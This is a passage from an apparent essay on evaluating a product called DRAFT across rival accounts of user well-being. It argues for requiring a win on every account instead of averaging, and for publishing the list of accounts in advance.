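| Conduct in the role | +10 to +20 | −40 to −25 |

For users who have said what they want to write, DRAFT is better under every account, so the company can release it for them without deciding which account is right. For other users, more data would narrow the range for well-being but would not settle the comparison, because actual and informed preferences already point in opposite directions. To reach a verdict, the company would have to argue that one of those two accounts is wrong.

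The evaluator should not average the rows. Their scales are not comparable, so she could get almost any average she liked by rescaling one of them. Requiring a win on every row avoids this, because rescaling a row never changes its sign.

The rule's main weakness is that it often gives no verdict. Adding an account to the table can make a decided comparison undecided, but never the reverse, so a critic can block any conclusion by adding an eccentric account. A company can also get the verdict it wants by dropping the accounts that prevent it. The company should therefore publish its list of accounts, and its reasons for leaving others out, before it sees the results.

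Known-answer tests help keep the list short. If the well-being row came from a survey that preferred the flattering version, the company should remove that survey and look for a better measure. It should keep well-being in the table, because the test discredited only the survey, not the account. Until the company finds a better measure, the range for that row covers every possible value, and even the comparison that DRAFT won is undecided again.
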